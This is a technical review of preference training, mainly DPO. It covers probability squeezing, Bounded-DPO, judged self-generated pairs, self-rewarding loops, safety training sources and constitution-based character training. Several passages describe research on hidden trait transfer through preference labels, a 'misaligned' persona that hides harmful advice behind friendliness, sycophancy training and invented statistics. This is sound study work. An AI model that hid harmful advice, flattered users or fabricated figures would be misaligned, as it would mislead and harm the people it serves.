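Rejecting the probable answer spreads its probability over the other two. Rejecting the improbable one, the disclaimer, also lowers the probability of the buses answer, which wasn't rejected, and all the lost probability goes to the answer with invented percentages. If the disclaimer was acceptable, one wrong label has made the model more likely to invent percentages, its worst fault.

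The chosen answer can cancel this effect. If the same step also raises the answer that names buses, the terms proportional to $p_i$ drop out, and the probability of inventing percentages falls to 0.41. Ren and Sutherland note that in real answers, the cancellation depends on the two answers having the same context. The context is identical at the first token where they differ, but after that each answer continues from its own opening, so the downward push on the rejected text has no matching upward push.

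In small Pythia and Qwen models trained with DPO on answers from other sources, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and paraphrases of both all became less probable. Over eight epochs, the total log-probability of the tokens that the model ranked first rose from −113 to −63. More supervised fine-tuning before DPO made this squeezing worse, because it concentrated the model's probability and left the rejected answers less probable when DPO began.

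Their remedy is to fine-tune on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable. Before DPO, the resulting model lost slightly more often than it won against one fine-tuned in the usual way. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. The extra fine-tuning leaves the answers' labels unchanged and only affects where the probability goes when DPO pushes the rejected answers down.

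Rejected answers that the model generated itself are less likely to cause squeezing until training has made them improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, also attributes squeezing to rejected answers that have become easy, because DPO reduces their weight but often not enough to suppress their gradients fully.

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested four combinations of sources on mathematics with two Baichuan2 models. The table shows the percentage of solutions to which GPT-4 gave full marks.

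| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset's | Model's own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Model's own | Qwen1.5 7B's | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset's | Qwen1.5 7B's | 26.8 | 46.6 |

The 13B model scored higher when the rejected answers were its own, regardless of where the chosen answers came from. The 33B model did so only when it had also written the chosen answers. Self-play pairs chosen answers from a dataset with rejected answers from the model itself, and this combination hardly changed either model's score.

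Cai and colleagues found that less probable rejected answers produced models that were better at programming, the opposite of what squeezing might suggest. The two results are compatible if the model's most probable answer is usually right. Squeezing then concentrates probability on a good answer, which makes the model more reliable but reduces variety. This would also fit the lower reliability of their 14B student model after training on its own failures. The same concentration would be harmful if the model's most probable answer were an invented statistic.

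### Changing the loss

The simplest way to protect the chosen answer is to add a likelihood term, which gives $L_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha L_{\text{SFT}}$. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop, though filtering raised the refusal rates more. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the new term easily outweighs the DPO term. With the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, it pushes up the chosen answer's likelihood at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. When they trained a small Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, the likelihood term pushed the probability of the chosen answers towards one and moved the model far from its reference. A model trained this way largely learns to imitate the chosen answers, including the cues to their source.

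Cho and colleagues limit the rejected term instead. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the model's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

Since the mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$, the loss has little to gain from making a rare answer even rarer. This also protects the chosen answer. For a single pair, a falling loss means that $\pi_\theta(y_c)/\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r)$ is at least as large as it was at the start, when it equalled $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)$. Combining the two facts gives

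$$\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) \geq (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the chosen answer can't lose more than half its probability. This guarantee applies to a single pair whose loss falls at every step. In a large dataset, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the guarantee doesn't cover those pairs.

DPO gives the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers equal weight throughout training. Cho et al. and Yan et al. both attribute DPO's trouble to the derivative of its loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. But training adjusts parameters rather than probabilities, and a change in the parameters alters a tiny probability by a correspondingly tiny amount, which cancels the growth in the derivative. Bounded-DPO does reduce the weight on the rejected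 answer's log-probability. With $\lambda=0.5$, the mixture multiplies that weight by one half at the start, and by one eleventh once the answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability.

The benefits on benchmarks are modest. The table compares scores on IFEval and GSM8K, from one run each.

| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
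| DPO with a likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Yan and colleagues weaken the rejected term in another way, by giving it a smaller $\beta$ than the chosen term. This worked better than ordinary DPO on mathematics. But on writing poems to strict rules, lowering the rejected answer's $\beta$ below about 0.08 brought no consistent improvement. They suspect that lowering it too far turns the method into something like supervised fine-tuning.

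A fixed setting may suit some pairs and not others. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, adjust the balance during training so as to, in the words of their subtitle, "suppress the loser, preserve the winner". Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and let $d_c$ and $d_r$ be the weights that the loss gives them. The chosen answer's log-probability then changes at the rate

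$$d_c\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - d_r\,(g_c\cdot g_r)$$

In DPO the weights are equal, so the chosen answer loses probability whenever $g_c\cdot g_r$ is larger than $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$. The CHES score has the same form, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients.

If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients and is positive, the chosen answer holds steady or rises while the rejected one holds steady or falls as long as

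$$\rho\,\frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_c\rVert} \;\leq\; \frac{d_c}{d_r} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_c\rVert}$$

Suppose the rejected answer's gradient is twice as long as the chosen one's and $\rho=0.8$. For the chosen answer to gain probability and the rejected one to lose it, the ratio of the chosen answer's weight to the rejected answer's must lie between 1.6 and 2.5. DPO's ratio of 1 is too low, so both answers lose probability. Reward calibration rescales the gradients to make the ratio 2, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. The range narrows as the gradients become more alike, and it almost disappears for two nearly identical refusals.

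Reward calibration helped most where ordinary training had gone badly wrong. On Mistral 7B, it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4, but an existing variant of DPO scored 36.4 without it. On Qwen2.5 7B, it raised DPO's average only from 44.8 to 45.3. These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, not whether a model trained with calibration would keep refusing unsafe requests.

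Two other methods also aim to control where probability goes. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo et al. (2026) trace squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply and pushing down rejected answers makes errors grow fastest. Their method favours parameters whose loss stays low under small changes to the output layer, and they report consistent improvements over DPO on three small models. In *C2-DPO*, Asadi et al. (2026) constrain how much probability can move between the chosen and rejected answers.

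### A stable loss with a wrong label

All of these losses still treat the label as correct. Cho and colleagues prove that for a single pair, Bounded-DPO's loss is lowest when the chosen answer has a probability of one and the rejected answer has a probability of zero. If the pair consists of two equally good refusals, reaching that minimum would eliminate one of them for no reason. Reward calibration has the same limitation, because it suppresses the rejected answer more dependably even when that answer is good. These methods can stop a wrong label from lowering the chosen answer's probability, which matters a great deal in the refusal experiment, but the model still learns to avoid an acceptable answer.

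Filtering out pairs whose answers are too similar removes some wrong labels, but it misses acceptable answers that differ from the chosen one. If the chosen answer about Southampton is a sentence and the model's own is an equally honest list, their embeddings may differ enough for the pair to pass the filter, and the model could then learn to avoid lists. The filter may also discard valuable pairs, such as an honest answer and a near copy with one invented figure. Whether the rejected answer deserves rejection depends on what it says, which can't be determined from its probability or its distance from the chosen answer.

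## When a judge decides which of the model's own answers to reject

Developers can avoid many false negatives by having a person or a model read the answers before labelling them. When the model in training writes both answers and a judge chooses between them, authorship no longer predicts the label. The first update then follows the judge's preferences.

### From judged pairs to a win rate

Suppose the model writes two independent answers to a prompt. Let $P(y \succ y')$ be the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$, with a coin toss for identical answers. An answer's win rate $w(y)$ is its average chance of beating another answer from the same model. Either of the two answers can win, so the chosen answers follow a distribution $p$ and the rejected answers a distribution $q$, where

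$$p(y) = 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y), \qquad q(y) = 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(1-w(y))$$

These add up to $2\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the chosen and rejected answers together reproduce the model's own distribution. The data therefore rank some of the model's habits above others without marking its habits in general as something to move away from.

At the first update, every pair has a weight of one half and the model still matches its reference, which gives

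$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_y 2\,\pi_\theta(y)\,(2w(y)-1)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = -2\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[w(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

The $-1$ drops out through the same cancellation that removes unfiltered rejections from the first update. Now let $W(\theta)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,w(y)$ be the trained model's win rate against its starting point. Its gradient is exactly the average on the right, so

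$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -2\beta\,\nabla_\theta W$$

The first DPO step is therefore a policy gradient step, the kind used in reinforcement learning to raise an expected reward, with the win rate as the reward.

The table compares two judges in the three-answer Southampton example, one who ranks answers by honesty and one who ranks them by length. We assume the list of percentages is the longest answer and the answer that names buses is the shortest. The "push" is $\pi(w-\tfrac12)$, the rate at which $W$ rises with an answer's own score.

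| Answer | Probability | Win rate, honesty judge | Push | Win rate, length judge | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents percentages | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.120 | 0.70 | +0.120 |
| Names buses, without figures | 0.3 | 0.75 | +0.075 | 0.15 | −0.105 |
| Opens by admitting it lacks current data | 0.1 | 0.95 | +0.045 | 0.35 | −0.015 |

The two judges read the same answers from the same model but push invented percentages equally hard in opposite directions. If a judge decides by honesty three-quarters of the time and by length otherwise, the pushes become −0.06, +0.03 and +0.03. Letting length decide a quarter of the labels therefore halves the pressure against inventing percentages.

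Developers usually sample more than two answers and pair the one the judge ranks highest with the one it ranks lowest. If the judge ranks $N$ answers without ties, the reward changes from $w$ to $w^{N-1}-(1-w)^{N-1}$. With three samples, the reward is still linear in $w$. With four, an answer that beats three-quarters of the others gets 41% of the top answer's push instead of half, so the best and worst answers count for slightly more.

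The match with the win rate holds only at the start of training. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives an example in which the model with the better DPO loss wins 54% of comparisons with the original model, while one with a worse loss wins 67%. Authorship still has no effect at the end of training, however. With unlimited data and a judge whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the judge's reward replaces the log density ratio between two sources, so a small $\beta$ exaggerates the judge's preferences rather than the differences between the sources.

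The formula also shows two cases where judging has little effect. The first is when the judge is indifferent between all the answers to a prompt, so every win rate is one half and the average push is zero. Similarly, *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that, for pairs sampled from the current model, low variance in the judge's preferences limits the size of the gradient. The second is when the answer is rare. If the model admits a lack of data only once in a thousand answers, the push towards that answer is at most 0.0005, however strongly the judge prefers it. With four samples per prompt, such an answer would turn up for about one prompt in 250, so the judge would rarely have the chance to select it.

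### Which preferences the judge passes on

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues make a similar distinction between a dataset's measurable preferences, the features that differ between the two answers in a pair, and its expressed preferences, the features that predict which answer wins. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding interpretable features, on the differences between paired answers in seven datasets.

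Judges' preferences often conflicted between datasets. On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it lowered the win rate by 14 points. A model's refusals would therefore tend to be rejected by LMArena voters but chosen by the HH-RLHF judges.

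Model judges have biases. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve model judges, found that most of them favoured longer answers more than human annotators did on most criteria. They also tended to favour answers from their own model family. This family bias has less effect when one model writes every answer, because all the answers come from the same family, but the answers still vary in length, so the length bias remains.

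A judge can even pass on a preference that has nothing to do with the task. Let $B$ be any measurable tendency of the model, such as the log-probability of naming cats as its favourite animal. The first update changes $B$ in proportion to

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big(w(y),\;\nabla_\theta B\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big)$$

The second quantity measures how much making the answer $y$ more likely also raises $B$. If the judge happens to prefer answers with a high value of this quantity, the tendency grows, even if no answer mentions an animal.

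Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested this with number sequences. A neutral model wrote the sequences, and a copy of it, prompted to love a particular animal, supplied the preference labels. Training a student on those labels raised its preference for the animal, and training on the reversed labels lowered it, though the effect was weak for pandas and the results weren't consistent across animals. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, derived a covariance of the same form for reinforcement learning. They established transfer in 17 of 48 settings, with small effects, and the transfer disappeared when they removed the difference between two judges' rewards. A judge can therefore pass on preferences that nobody asked it to apply.

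### A model that judges itself

The best-known early case of a model judging its own answers is the self-rewarding method from January 2024. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt, scored each one three times and trained with DPO, with the best answer as the preferred example and the worst as the rejected one. The improved model wrote and judged the answers for a second round.

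Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings on 78.7% of pairs before the first round of DPO and 81.7% after the second. Its answers became 2.3 times as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain in win rate, although they reached the same verdict as GPT-4 in their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts. They did not evaluate safety.

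The researchers set some of the values in this loop by writing the scoring rubric, which awards up to five points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Human annotators also had an influence, because the researchers kept only the scoring examples that ranked answers in the same order as the annotators had. The rest came from how the model interpreted the rubric.

Honesty isn't on the list, although one point goes to answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". An answer with invented percentages could easily outscore a disclaimer on coverage and expertise, unless the judge detected that the figures were invented. A model that invented them because it lacked the real ones is ill-equipped to detect this.

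Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theory of the method. To make it tractable, they replace the rubric with the model's own log-probability, so that $r_t(y)=\log\pi_t(y)$. Substituting this reward into the DPO solution gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. The Southampton model would then become more consistent but no more honest, because it would invent percentages 78% of the time after one round and 94% after two, up from 60%.

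Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. But they measure a model's quality by how much probability it gives to its own most likely answer. In the formula above, the ranking of the answers never changes, so the starting model alone determines which answer ends up most likely. Their result explains well how self-judging can make a model more decisive, but it gives no reason to expect better values. Those would have to come from outside the loop, such as from the rubric or the human rankings.

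Later methods try to improve the judge as well. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also decides which of its own judgments are better and trains on those. When two answers have similar scores, the method picks the shorter one, which counteracts the growth in length.

### Safety training with different sources of pairs

The clearest case for judging a model's own answers comes from a safety experiment in April 2025. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of SPACE, trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on each model using the same 10,000 safety prompts, with pairs from one of seven sources.

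In three of these sources, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool. Depending on the source, the pool contained the model's own answers, those of six models of similar size, or those of eleven models including GPT-4o. A fourth source used the dataset's original human labels. The other three always rejected the model's own answer in favour of one from GPT-4o, one from a larger model, or the answer humans had chosen in the original dataset.

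Wang and colleagues then gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard safety test, and asked GPT-4o to rate the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of replies rated 5, the most harmful.

| Source of pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, judged | 16 | 3 | 29 | 14 |
| Six similar models, judged | 26 | 17 | 40 | 28 |
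| All eleven models, judged | 30 | 5 | 39 | 22 |
| Original pairs, human labels | 27 | 25 | 41 | 26 |
| GPT-4o's answer over own | 56 | 52 | 66 | 54 |
| Larger model's answer over own | 50 | 62 | 68 | 55 |
| Human-chosen answer over own | 64 | 56 | 68 | 57 |

All six models had the lowest rate when they were trained on pairs of their own answers, with a judge deciding which answer to reject. This fits poorly with Pan and colleagues' view that the quality of the chosen answer matters most, since GPT-4o probably wrote better answers than a 7-billion-parameter model.

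To explain the result, Wang and colleagues looked at the training loss. It fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, but declined slowly when a judge picked both the chosen and rejected answers from the model's own. A pair whose loss has fallen to 0.01 has a weight of about 0.01 in the gradient, one-fiftieth of its initial weight. If a difference in style is enough to lower the loss that far, the pair then has too little influence on training for the model to learn much about safety from it.

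Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, but when the model wrote both answers and a judge chose between them, the chosen and rejected answers overlapped. Across all the models and datasets, harmful compliance was lowest when the classifier did moderately well. They infer that highly separable pairs teach the model superficial cues, while barely separable pairs contain too little information about safety.

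### Superficial cues or a missing judge

This explanation is plausible, but neither observation shows what the models learned. If every chosen answer refused a harmful request and every rejected answer complied, a linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly by the behaviour the developers wanted to teach, and the loss would probably also fall quickly.

Wang and colleagues tried to find the cues by removing them. The pairs with human-chosen answers gave a harmful compliance rate of 51%. In separate tests, the rate was 49% after they equalised the average length of the two sides, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs with equal relevance scores. They conclude that more complex, hidden features were responsible.

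That could be right, because removing three features leaves many others. In *Style over Substance* (2026), a study of preference data for descriptions of emotion, a classifier using only word frequencies identified with 99.5% accuracy which of seven systems had written a text. But these controls also had no safety judge for any pair, which is a simpler explanation that fits their failure equally well.

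The three direct pairings rejected the model's own answer without checking whether it was safe. When the model had already refused, rejecting that refusal created a false negative, and Razin and colleagues showed that training on pairs of refusals can make a model refuse less. The averages in the table are consistent with this, ranging from 14% to 28% for the four sources with a judge and from 54% to 57% for the three without one. Adding a judge seems to matter considerably more than changing who writes the answers.

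Wang and colleagues describe a variant in which the reward model chooses between GPT-4o's answer and the model's own. Safety results for this variant would help distinguish the two explanations, but their full table of safety results doesn't include it. The table also has no rates from before DPO, so we can't tell whether the direct pairings made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

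Only the comparisons among pools judged by the reward model come close to isolating the effect of where the answers came from, and their evidence is weaker. For Llama 3.1, judged pairs of its own answers gave 16%, and the pool of eleven models gave 30%. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 2 to 26 points if the two sets of replies are treated as independent. For three of the six models, the difference was only two or three points. All six differences favour the model's own answers, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although the six results are not fully independent because every model faced the same 100 prompts.

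The advantage of own answers also depends on using GPT-4o's ratings. Wang and colleagues ran a second count that treated replies as harmful whenever they lacked standard refusal phrases. By this count, answers from the pool of eleven models did better than own answers for five of the six models and tied on Llama 3.1. Keyword matching misses refusals in unusual wording, so GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable.

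The safety test also didn't include harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored a perfect 0%. The general benchmarks can't show whether a model refuses harmless requests, because they mostly score multiple-choice answers. In separate runs on general prompts, training models to prefer GPT-4o's answers over their own gave higher TruthfulQA scores than training them on pairs of their own answers ranked by a judge. The difference was 4 to 11 points across all six models. The judge-ranked pairs therefore gave the best results on refusing harmful requests but not on avoiding common falsehoods.

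### The same answers with different labels

Huang and Goyal (2025) ran a better test of source cues in *DCRM*, keeping both answers fixed and changing only the labels. For each of 60,000 prompts, they collected one answer from Gemma 2 9B and one from Mistral 7B. In one dataset a reward model chose the better answer, and in the other Gemma's answer was always chosen. The reward model picked Gemma's answer about 70% of the time, so the two datasets' labels differed on about 30% of pairs.

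They trained two Llama models on these datasets and on judged pairs in which a single model wrote both answers. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Training pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Own answers, judged | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemma's answers, judged | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Mistral's answers, judged | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Gemma against Mistral, judged | 14.1 | 20.0 |
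| Gemma always over Mistral | 13.3 | 10.3 |

Llama 3.2's win rate was nearly twice as high with judged labels as with fixed labels, which left the model worse than before training. The gap was small for Llama 2. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fixed labels did slightly better than judged ones for Llama 3.2. On AlpacaEval, training Llama 3.2 on judged pairs from Gemma alone worked as well as training it on its own answers. It may matter more that both answers in a pair come from the same model than that they come from the model being trained.

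To see what the models had learned, Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o mini name the three most prominent differences between answers, then counted how many were improvements in relevant qualities such as helpfulness or truthfulness. In the training pairs, 40% of the differences were such improvements with judged labels and 36% with fixed labels. Between Llama 3.2's answers before and after training, the figures were 34% and 23%. The model trained on fixed labels had picked up more incidental differences. For example, Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and this carried over to the trained model's answers.

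A short proof in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* explains why fixed labels encourage this. Suppose the chosen answers contain some feature with probability $f_c$ and the rejected answers, written independently, contain it with probability $f_r$. Guessing the label from that feature alone then succeeds with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|f_c-f_r|$$

If a teacher uses headings in 90% of its answers and the student in 30%, headings alone predict with 80% accuracy whether an answer was chosen or rejected, and a larger dataset doesn't make them less predictive. When one model writes both answers, each is equally likely to have headings, so the rate differs between chosen and rejected answers only to the extent that the judge's preferences correlate with headings.

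The same paper reports that a classifier using only formatting features could tell chosen from rejected solutions to math problems, scoring 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where guessing would score 50%. Small OLMo 2 models gained 4.8 points on average when trained on judged data with many authors and lost 0.1 when trained on data with two fixed authors. Adding authors without a judge helped three of four other models but closed only part of the gap.

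Huang and Goyal combine wanted and unwanted differences in a single measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_c-r_r)-\tfrac12}{e+d+1}$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, $e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and $d$ is the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores highly if the chosen answer's reward is clearly higher and the two answers otherwise differ little. Among the datasets in the table, those with a single author had the highest averages and the one with fixed labels had the lowest.

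Across a larger set of training runs, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval. When Llama 3.2 was trained on its own answers, using DCRM to choose pairs from an existing pool raised its score from 22.8 to 24.8. The benefit depended mostly on the judge. When Huang and Goyal dropped the reward margin and chose Llama 2's pairs only for their similarity, its score fell from 22.4 to 14.8. Minimal differences between answers are useful only if they are the right ones, and DCRM uses the reward model's scores to identify those. If the reward model gives higher scores to long answers, extra length raises DCRM's numerator even when it doesn't improve the answer.

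Developers who need answers from another source can try to balance the cues instead. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a method for teaching models new facts, adds pairs that agree on the facts and differ only in style, with their labels reversed. If a fraction $p$ of the pairs differ in fact, each style-only pair gets a weight of $p/(1-p)$. The average style difference then cancels at the start of training if it is equally large in both groups. The model can still learn style later in training if style is correlated with the facts from pair to pair.

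### Refusals in the model's own words

Unlike the AdvBench experiment, Bilibili's *Index SLM Technical Report* (July 2026) checks whether safety training made its 1.9-billion-parameter model refuse too much. No judge ranked the answers. The chosen answer was a refusal written either by a person or by the model under a system prompt, and the rejected answer was the model's ordinary response.

In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, training on human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities. Training on self-generated refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects. According to the report, this was because the model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, so learning them required larger changes. The report gives no figures for either effect.

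Its one example suggests another possible cause. In response to a question about how to create a computer virus, the human-written refusal apologises and invites a different question, without mentioning viruses. This reply would fit any prompt, so a model could lower its loss by producing it everywhere. The self-generated refusal names the request and declines to give steps for creating a virus, which ties it to the prompt. Having people write equally specific refusals would show whether authorship or wording made the difference.

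## Character training against the model's default answers

Pairs of answers can train a model in a narrow behaviour, such as refusing unsafe requests. Character training uses similar pairs to give a model a broad disposition, such as kindness or candour, so it comes closer than most preference training to teaching values. Leading AI companies do it but publish few details, and a lecture by Lambert describes it as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

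Maiya and colleagues published the first open version of character training in November 2025. They trained three small models to take on eleven personas, using a stronger model's in-character answers as the chosen answers. As in self-play fine-tuning, the rejected answers were those the model being trained gave by default, whether good or bad.

### From a constitution to a character

Each persona starts from a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The "flourishing" constitution commits the assistant to honesty and the good of humanity. The "loving" one describes a tone that is "calm, patient, and supportive", and the "misaligned" one describes an assistant that hides harmful advice behind a friendly manner. Most of the others concern style, such as sarcasm or poetry.

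The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt, along with instructions to embody the traits without mentioning them. Lambert, a co-author, writes in his newsletter Interconnects that this model was excellent at following such instructions. The student (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B) answers the same prompts without a constitution. These combine LIMA, a general instruction dataset, with about 500 prompts written to bring out the traits.

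Training uses DPO with $\beta=0.1$, plus a per-token KL penalty and a likelihood term on the chosen answers with a coefficient of 0.1. If the likelihood term sums over an answer's tokens, as DPO does, its push toward the chosen answer is initially twice as strong as DPO's. If it averages over 200 tokens, its push is initially a hundredth as strong as DPO's, but it doesn't fade as the margin grows, as DPO's does. Either way, the model learns GLM's style from this term along with the character.

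From the first step, DPO's rejected answers also push the student slightly away from its most common answers. The effect of exact samples from the student would cancel out on average, but Maiya and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours probable tokens. If temperature acted on whole answers, an answer with a probability of 0.6 in the three-answer Southampton example would make up 69% of the samples.

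After DPO, the student writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, with the constitution in its prompt. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tune it on these transcripts without the constitution. This introspection stage has no rejected answers, so we can't tell from the finished models' scores what the rejections contributed.

### Separating the character from the teacher

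GLM's chosen answers differ from the student's for two reasons: GLM was playing a character, and GLM is a different model. Let $p_T(y \mid c)$ be the teacher's distribution over answers with the constitution $c$ in its prompt, $p_T(y)$ its distribution without the constitution, and $q_S(y)$ the student's default distribution. Then, for any answer to a given prompt,

$$\log\frac{p_T(y \mid c)}{q_S(y)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_T(y \mid c)}{p_T(y)}}_{\text{trait term}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_T(y)}{q_S(y)}}_{\text{source term}}$$

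The trait term measures what the constitution changes in the teacher, and the source term measures how the teacher differs from the student without the constitution. At the ideal optimum of plain DPO, the student's log-ratio equals the sum of the two terms divided by $\beta$, up to a constant, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 magnifies both terms tenfold.

For example, suppose that answers to the Southampton question differ in honesty and in format. The student is honest 20% of the time and uses headings 10% of the time. By default, the teacher is also honest 20% of the time, but it uses headings 80% of the time. With a constitution that calls for honesty, the teacher is honest 80% of the time and uses headings as often as before.

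| Answer | Student | Teacher | Teacher with constitution | Trait term | Source term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents percentages, plain sentence | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.04 | −1.39 | −1.50 | −2.89 |
| Invents percentages, with headings | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.16 | −1.39 | +2.08 | +0.69 |
| Admits it lacks data, plain sentence | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.16 | +1.39 | −1.50 | −0.12 |
| Admits it lacks data, with headings | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.64 | +1.39 | +2.08 | +3.47 |

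The plain admission scores high on the trait term but low on the source term, and its sum is −0.12. The answer with invented percentages under headings shows the opposite pattern and has a sum of +0.69, so the training signal ranks the fabrication above the honest answer. Averaged over the chosen answers, the trait term is 0.83 and the source term is 1.36, so most of what separates the chosen answers from the student's is unrelated to honesty.

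In long answers, the source term could be much larger and leave the student little to learn about character. Wang and colleagues suspected a similar problem in safety training when they used GPT-4o's answers as the preferred examples and a model's own answers as the rejected ones.

The sample answers in Maiya and colleagues' paper suggest that students learn something besides the persona. The original Llama used numbered lists and bold labels to answer the sample prompts for seven of the eleven personas. After DPO, none of those seven answers contained a list, whether the persona was misaligned or loving, although the constitutions don't mention lists. The cause may be GLM's habits or the role-play instructions that every persona shares. Those instructions belong to the trait term because they are part of the teacher's prompt.

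*Open Character Training: Does model size matter?* (2026), a replication on a personal blog, gives more direct evidence of the source term. Its author trained a reward model on pairs for the sycophantic persona, then used it to train Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning. Llama's answers became shorter and began in repetitive ways. Starting from the original model with a stronger KL penalty removed these quirks, but then no sycophancy developed. The author concluded that the reward model classified style rather than character. This was a low-budget experiment on one persona, and DPO on similar pairs did produce sycophancy, so the pairs contained some information about character even if the reward model did not learn it.

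### One model, two prompts

If the student writes the chosen answers itself, with the constitution in its prompt, then $p_T(y)=q_S(y)$, so the source term is $\log 1 = 0$ for every answer and only the trait term remains.

The trait term has its own bias, however. If $p(y)$ is the model's average over a set of possible constitutions, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid c)}{p(y)} = \log\frac{p(c \mid y)}{p(c)}$$

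so the term measures how strongly an answer gives away the constitution behind it. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024) trains models to increase the average of this quantity, which is the mutual information between constitution and answer. Conspicuous displays of a trait score well on it. After the introspection stage, the flourishing Llama tended to add phrases such as "As someone who cares about your health and wellbeing". That phrase is better evidence of a caring constitution than quietly sound medical advice.

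Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, used contrasting prompts before DPO became common. One model writes both answers, once as a "harmless" assistant and once as a "harmful" one, and the prompt alone determines the label. The pairs then train a preference model, which guides reinforcement learning. Neither answer is the model's default, so the contrast is

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid c_+)}{p(y \mid c_-)}$$

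which is the trait term of the good prompt minus that of the bad one. Yang and colleagues advise keeping the wording of the two prompts as similar as possible, so that the answers differ in the intended attribute and little else.

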